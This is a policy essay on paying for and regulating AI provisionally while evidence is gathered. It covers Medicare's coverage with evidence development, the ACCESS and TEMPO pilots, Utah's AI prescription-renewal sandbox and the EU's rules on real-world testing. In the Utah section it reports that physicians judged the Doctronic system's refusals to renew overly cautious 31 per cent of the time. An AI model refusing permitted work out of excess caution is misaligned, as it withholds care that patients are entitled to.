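Under the proposal, CMS would learn what the software costs and how often hospitals bill for it. The proposal includes no clinical comparison, so a product that failed to help patients would be paid like one that did. The American College of Radiology (ACR) describes 2027 as a transitional year in which CMS would keep existing new-technology rates instead of setting new ones from claims. CMS also calls the policy interim. In *CMS signals intent to revamp how it pays for clinical software*, Palmer (2026) reports that the agency wants a later payment structure to reflect effects on patients, so CMS could still make payment conditional on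 recording outcomes.

For inpatient care, CMS has moved towards requiring evidence before payment. Hospitals can claim a temporary add-on payment for some new technologies. ACR's *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change* gives the example of an AI tool that flags urgent findings on CT scans, for which the add-on is up to $137.53 per case in fiscal year 2027. Some products have been able to qualify through an alternative pathway, but starting with applications for 2028, CMS will close it and require every applicant to show a substantial clinical improvement.

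ACCESS, a ten-year Medicare experiment that began in July 2026, pays organisations for results when they use technology to manage chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, back pain and depression. They receive half the payment at the start, and CMS withholds the rest until it sees the outcomes, according to PHTI. More than 150 organisations have joined. *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the program will extend to chronic lung disease, substance use disorder and quitting tobacco. ACCESS does not require AI, but its low rates favour companies that automate.

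CMS judges concrete measures, such as blood pressure, blood sugar, or patients' scores for pain and mood, largely against a clinical target or the patient's own starting point. This is a weak comparison because people tend to enrol when their readings are high, and high readings tend to fall on the next measurement even without treatment. A company can therefore be paid partly for improvement it did not cause. CMS has to evaluate the whole experiment separately, which may correct for this, but a finding that ACCESS works would not identify which software worked. On the other hand, a company whose patients do badly loses money within a year or so, far sooner than it would face any consequence under CED.

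In December 2025, the FDA announced a pilot called TEMPO alongside ACCESS and linked the two. TEMPO lets selected manufacturers supply digital devices to ACCESS patients before the FDA has authorised them for that use. The FDA chooses not to enforce certain requirements, and in return the manufacturer collects and reports data on how the device performs. TEMPO is closer to provisional deployment than CED is, because the permission itself is provisional. The FDA planned to take about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas and did not set a common comparison group for them. If the data are poor, the FDA can resume enforcement, which would take the device off the market for that use.

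In a November 2026 roadmap, CMS set the standard that AI should be "better than today" in safety and effectiveness. It wants to weigh the software's errors against the delays and avoidable mistakes of existing care. It also proposes outcome-based payment for AI in chronic disease, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching, Bettelheim reports. Comparing AI with actual care rather than perfection is sensible, but "today" differs between a teaching hospital and a rural clinic without a specialist, and somebody has to measure it. A federal official told an industry event that the government did not want a "quality industrial complex" around reporting, according to Fierce Healthcare's *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*. The roadmap is a statement of intent and sets no penalty for failing the standard.

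None of the CED decisions on CMS's list by June 2026 concerns an AI tool. Companies have had easier ways to get Medicare coverage. Since late 2024, for example, Medicare's regional contractors have covered AI analysis of plaque in the heart's arteries, and hospitals have been able to bill roughly $950 for it without enrolling anyone in a study. A company whose tool is already covered this way would gain little by asking for a national decision that might require a trial.

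### Would the policy fit software?

The hardest problem is that the product changes. A heart valve stays nearly the same over a two-year study, but a company may update its software several times in that period. The FDA lets manufacturers get some updates approved in advance and make them without a new application. If a study covers four versions with equal numbers of patients, each version has a quarter of the data and twice the margin of error of the full study. Pooling the versions restores the precision but gives an average that may not be accurate for any of them.

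Neither Navathe nor PHTI works out a study design to deal with this, but trial methods offer a workable one. The software can log which version it used for each patient. Before an update goes live, the company runs the new version on stored cases from the study and counts how often the output differs. If clinicians react to a given output as before, the update can change the rate of any outcome by at most the share of patients whose output changed. In the Taiwanese trial, death rates differed by 0.7 percentage points. An update that altered the output for one patient in 500 could shift the death rate by no more than 0.2 points, so the old result would largely stand. An update that altered the output for one in ten would need a new comparison. So would a redesigned alert or a new group of patients, because clinicians might then react differently to the same output.

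The second difficulty is that the software's effect depends partly on the hospital. Epic, the medical records company, supplied hospitals with a sepsis model that missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis in an outside test at the University of Michigan and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all inpatients. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite it as a warning about tools that spread before validation. Staff who receive that many alerts may start to ignore them, and a hospital with spare nurses will respond differently from one without. Registry data would therefore mix the software's effect with the quality of the hospitals that bought it.

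When a trial randomises patients, doctors may still apply what they learned from the software to patients in the control group. Randomising hospitals or clinical teams reduces this problem. Yao and colleagues (2021) randomised 120 primary care teams in the United States, half of which received AI readings of electrocardiograms. Among 22,641 patients, doctors newly diagnosed weak pumping of the heart in 2.1 per cent with the software and 1.6 per cent without it. If every hospital wants the tool, a payer can randomise when each one starts using it and compare those that have it with those still waiting.

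This design needs many more patients than a trial that randomises individuals, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar results. The required number is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per hospital and *ρ* measures how similar their results are. With 500 patients per hospital and a *ρ* of only 0.01, the trial needs about six times as many patients.

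Outcomes are easier to track for software than for valves and drugs, because hospitals already hold the data in electronic records and Medicare claims show deaths and readmissions. Following 60,000 patients therefore need not cost much more than following 10,000. But records are poor at capturing pain or quality of life, and a tool that tests for a disease more thoroughly will increase the number of recorded diagnoses. The main outcome should therefore be one that the software cannot increase just by detecting more disease, such as death or an emergency admission.

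Another copy of an AI program costs almost nothing, so its maker could supply it free to trial hospitals and bring the results to CMS before asking for a fee. Medicare cannot run a CED study of most heart valves without paying, because each patient needs an expensive implant and an operation. This difference weakens the basic case for using CED for AI and favours evidence before payment, as in the RAPID pathway. Some case for CED remains, since hospitals still have to connect the software, retrain staff and redesign their work, which PHTI identifies as a major expense. The low cost of each use also makes a per-use fee risky, because a company can expand use across a whole hospital long before the study's results are available. A cap on paid uses until then would limit this risk.

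Medicare cannot apply CED to software it does not pay for separately. Hospitals buy many tools out of the fixed payments they receive for a patient's care, and the sepsis model came with their records system, so Medicare had no payment to withhold from the vendor. For tools like these, the condition would have to come from the FDA, hospital accreditation or the buyer's contract. Medicare does have a payment it can make conditional for the 36 codes in the new software category.

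Even for those, product-by-product decisions would be too slow. CMS has averaged fewer than two CED decisions a year, while the FDA now authorises hundreds of AI devices. CMS could write one set of terms for the whole category. A new code's separate fee would lapse after, say, four years unless the company had reported a controlled comparison on an agreed outcome. Products whose errors could kill would need a randomised trial, while a tool that only saves reading time would only have to show that patients do no worse. This would be closer to the German app directory than to CED as CMS has practised it, and CMS might need the new authority from Congress that Navathe describes.

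## Could the same bargain govern AI outside medicine?

Proposals that explicitly apply CED to AI cover only clinical uses. Nobody appears to have published a detailed version for AI in general, so the case for one rests on analogy. The closest schemes outside medicine include only parts of the policy. For example, *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?* (2026) proposes an evidence standard for planning software in industry. A company sets its criteria before the test and ties each pattern of results to a next step. Stable benefit leads to monitored or phased deployment. Benefit in only some conditions leads to restricted use, with the old system as a fallback, and unclear results lead to more data collection, redesign or postponement. This is in effect an exit rule, but the company applies it to itself and loses nothing if it ignores the result.

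### When is it worth starting before the evidence is in?

In 2012, University of York health economists Karl Claxton and Simon Walker each led a paper that gave payers a way to decide whether patients should get an unproven treatment while research continues. The papers distinguished "only in research", where only people in a study get the treatment, from "approval with research", where every eligible patient gets it while the study runs. CED is formally "only in research", although a registry that any hospital can join comes close to "approval with research".

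The choice depends partly on the value of information, meaning how much better later decisions would be if the payer knew more. *Quantitative benefit–harm assessment for setting research priorities* explains that analysts estimate this value by modelling how a study would reduce uncertainty and how practice and health would change as a result. The payer weighs that value against the benefit patients lose by waiting. It must also consider costs it cannot recover if it later withdraws the treatment, such as equipment and training. Early use can also make the study impossible, because patients who can already get the treatment rarely agree to be randomized, and a manufacturer already selling it has little reason to pay for a trial. In that case, "only in research" may be right even for a treatment that looks beneficial on present evidence.

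Suppose an AI tool has a 60 per cent chance of doing 1,000 units of good a year and a 40 per cent chance of doing 1,000 units of harm. It has a useful life of ten years, and a two-year study would settle which kind of tool it is. Until then the expected yield is 200 units a year (600 minus 400). After the study, users keep the tool only if it is good, so the expected yield rises to 600 a year. Ignoring the cost of the study, the options compare as follows:

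| Option | Years 1–2 | Years 3–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt permanently, no study | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Wait for the study | 0 | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Use provisionally during the study | 400 | 4,800 | 5,200 |

Provisional use beats waiting by only 400 units, the expected net benefit of using the tool during the two-year study. A harmful tool that stays in use after the study does 8,000 units of harm over the remaining eight years, so provisional use does worse than waiting if the chance of withdrawing a harmful tool is below 87.5 per cent. It also does worse if the study takes more than three years under provisional use but still takes two under waiting. If the study under provisional use takes four years, the length of the shortest CED cycle that had ended by 2022, the total for provisional use falls to 4,400 units. A set-up cost of more than 1,000 units would also make waiting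 the better option, because those who wait pay it only for a good tool.

All this assumes that someone would run the study without deployment. If nobody would, waiting produces no evidence, and provisional use is better even if no one ever withdraws a harmful tool. The case for waiting therefore depends largely on how much a developer can learn before the public uses the system. Laboratory tests and small volunteer trials can measure error rates, but they are a poor guide to how thousands of caseworkers will behave after relying on the software for a year.

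### What could replace the power to refuse payment?

Medicare can make companies collect data because it can refuse to pay them. Public procurement gives a government the same power over the AI it buys. The UK government's *Reference Operating Model* already divides public-sector AI projects into a pilot, a managed beta, a beta and live use, with evidence required at each gate. It also warns teams not to treat pilot results as proof that a system is ready for live use. A contract could add a penalty by stopping payment on a fixed date unless the supplier has reported an agreed comparison. This would not affect systems that only private firms buy.

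A time-limited licence can also bind private firms. California's permits for driverless cars are a partial precedent, since companies had to report collisions and the state could suspend a permit. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. So a regulator can withdraw a system quickly after a visible injury, but it would be much harder to act on a harm that emerges slowly and shows up only in statistics. The regulator also needs a way to check what the company reports.

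Insurers could also demand data before covering a system. But they price only the losses that someone can claim for, and the law on which losses from AI qualify is unsettled. In *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (Marketplace, 2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said that courts have not yet worked out whether the company behind an AI prescriber is responsible for its mistakes as a doctor would be.

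A regulatory sandbox, in which a company operates under supervision and relaxed rules, comes closest to CED. Utah's is open to AI in any regulated field, and the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it makes sandbox agreements mainly to gather evidence. The best-documented case is medical, but Utah permits the service without paying for it, and a regulator in another field could do the same.

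### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Doctronic, a health technology company, has an AI system that renews prescriptions a licensed clinician has already written. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle. The system checks a prescription database, asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health, then approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. It covers about 190 drugs and no controlled substances. Utah promised not to enforce its professional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

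The two sides signed the contract in October 2025, and the office published it as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision after it is made, and from then on they review 5 to 10 per cent each month. The office later tightened the first step by requiring 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance. Doctronic must report each month how many requests the system accepted and refused and how often physicians agreed with it. It must also report complaints and any patient harm it learns of. Either side can end the agreement at any time, and injured patients keep their right to sue.

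Permission lapses after twelve months unless the office extends it. This is stricter than CED, under which Medicare keeps paying if nobody acts. The first term ran until October 2026.

The first five months of data are encouraging about safety but contain little on benefit. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and that physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. Counting a second physician's approval raises agreement to 97 per cent, but the second physician reviewed only cases the first had not approved, so agreement could only go up. When the system declined to renew, physicians thought it overly cautious 31 per cent of the time. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since started an independent review.

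Utah set a pass mark for a similar pilot by another company, Legion Health. Physicians must agree with more than 98 per cent of the system's first 250 decisions and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's original contract lists agreement as a benchmark but gives no pass mark, and neither 91 nor 97 per cent would meet Legion's. However, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other. If so, two doctors may not reach 98 per cent agreement either, and it makes sense to compare the system's disagreement rate with the rate at which doctors disagree with each other. Utah now expects companies to publish that comparison every quarter.

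A bigger weakness is that agreement with a doctor doesn't show how patients fare. About three months after launch, the office wrote on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but that it had no robust evidence of benefit because most outcome measures would come in later phases. Doctronic also has to report only the harm it hears about, and a patient who falls ill after a bad renewal is likely to go to a doctor or an emergency department rather than tell the company. The contract has no comparison group. Utah could learn much more by offering the service to a random half of eligible patients and comparing pharmacy records and emergency visits in both groups.

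Doctors have objected to the pilot on other grounds. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension and complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The American College of Physicians argued that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a past president of the American Medical Association, gave the example of a patient who walks in with a new tremor, which an automated system might never detect. He was speaking at a Consumer Technology Association event covered by Fierce Healthcare. The state kept the pilot running, set up a working group with the board and strengthened the health record requirements.

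A sandbox can also waive only the laws of the government that runs it. Utah cannot waive federal rules, although the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised this point about a newer pilot, in which an app from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne creams. A physician approves them for the first 100 patients, and the app then prescribes on its own for the next 500, with a daily review afterwards. Utah moved on to this harder task before its first pilot had produced outcome evidence, and it has about 40 more proposals to consider.

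### Real-world testing in the European Union

The EU AI Act of 2024 keeps testing and ordinary use further apart. Before a company can test an unreleased high-risk system, such as software for hiring or credit scoring, on real people, it must send a test plan to the national regulator. In most cases it can start if the regulator does not object within 30 days. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time, with a narrow exception for law enforcement. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

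This is close to "only in research". The permission ends with the test, and the company must then meet the Act's ordinary requirements before it can sell the system. The Act does not require the test to include a comparison group or show an effect on outcomes. Six months is long enough to count a hiring tool's errors, but too short to find out whether the people it recommends are still in the job two years later. Utah gives companies more time and lets them offer a real service, but with weaker guarantees that anyone can undo a mistake.

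### How much evidence should come before regulation?

Extending this bargain beyond medicine would bear on an existing dispute about the role of evidence in AI policy. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue that governments should base rules on evidence and use rules to produce it, through transparency requirements, incident reporting and outside assessment. Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept the value of evidence but warn that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks. They point to debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for evidence-based policy helped industries delay regulation. They propose 15 regulatory goals for finding and studying risks.

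The two positions are closer than they sound, since both involve governments making companies disclose more. They differ on what should happen while the evidence is missing. CED in its American form is open to Casper and colleagues' objection, because the product stays on the market even if the study is never finished. A scheme in which permission lapses without a result largely avoids this objection, because a company that delays would lose its market. Such a deadline would also remove some useful systems whose makers could not afford a good study, so a regulator might have to pay for the comparison itself.

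### Where the bargain breaks down

Rare harms are hard to detect in a trial period. If a system handles *n* cases without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval). For the 1,250 requests in the two fully reviewed stages of Legion's pilot, that limit is about one in 400. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000, a regulator would need about 300,000 cases without a serious failure, and would have to be sure that any such failure would be noticed.

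Stopping an AI system cannot undo irreversible harm it has already caused. In the worked example, suppose that a harmful tool also causes a single permanent loss soon after release, and that a small study could prevent it. Since the tool has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, a loss of more than 1,000 units would outweigh the advantage of provisional use. A loss of 100,000 units would make provisional use far worse than doing nothing. The problem is clear for an AI model whose weights (the numbers that make it work) anyone can download, because its developer cannot recall the copies.

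AI outside medicine also affects many people who do not use it. A patient can refuse to join a CED study, but the pedestrian in San Francisco had not agreed to anything, and an applicant whom a hiring tool rejects may never learn that the employer used one. The example misses this problem because it combines benefits and harms as if the same people received both. A tool could pass such a test by saving employers a lot of money while treating some applicants unfairly. A fair bargain would need separate limits on harm to third parties and compensation that does not require proof of negligence.

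The bargain would also need an agreed outcome to measure. Medicine has survival and hospital admissions, and health economists can combine length and quality of life in a single unit, the quality-adjusted life year. No comparable measure exists for a general chatbot that people use for homework, legal questions and companionship. If a regulator picked one, it would encourage the developer to improve that number even if the chatbot got worse in other ways.

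Short product lives reduce the value of a study as well. If the tool in the example lasted only three years, provisional use would yield 1,000 units, against 600 for either waiting or outright adoption. If it lasted two years, the result would arrive just as the tool was going out of use, and would be useful only if it also applied to the tool's successor. The update checks that could work for clinical software could help here, but not when a company replaces the whole system.

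### Gates for some systems, trials for others

Recent American proposals call for testing the most powerful AI models before release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Carvao sees the return to early testing as a course correction under pressure in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*. A proposal from Dartmouth (2026) would go further by creating a federal agency with an interdisciplinary board to review the highest-impact systems before deployment.

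These are gates, since the developer cannot release the model in exchange for data about its effects. A gate suits dangers that testers can look for before release and that nobody could reverse afterwards, such as help with building a weapon. It is much less useful for finding out whether an AI tutor improves learning, which depends on how pupils and teachers use it over a school year. A model could therefore pass a safety gate and still enter schools on provisional terms.

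Supporters of provisional use can answer many of the objections by confining it to tasks where mistakes are reversible and results are measurable. Utah's AI office applies a version of this rule, becoming less willing to test a system as the harm from a wrong answer gets greater and harder to undo. Outside medicine, a city could let software check planning applications for missing documents while officials still make every decision. It could assign applications at random to the software or the usual process, then compare waiting times, errors and successful appeals after a year. Because the old process would still be running, the city could drop the software with little disruption.

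Such limits have to apply to the task as well as the product, because the same model that finds a missing form could also draft the refusal. They also exclude many of the uses that worry people most, including those with rare but catastrophic failures and those that affect people who cannot opt out.
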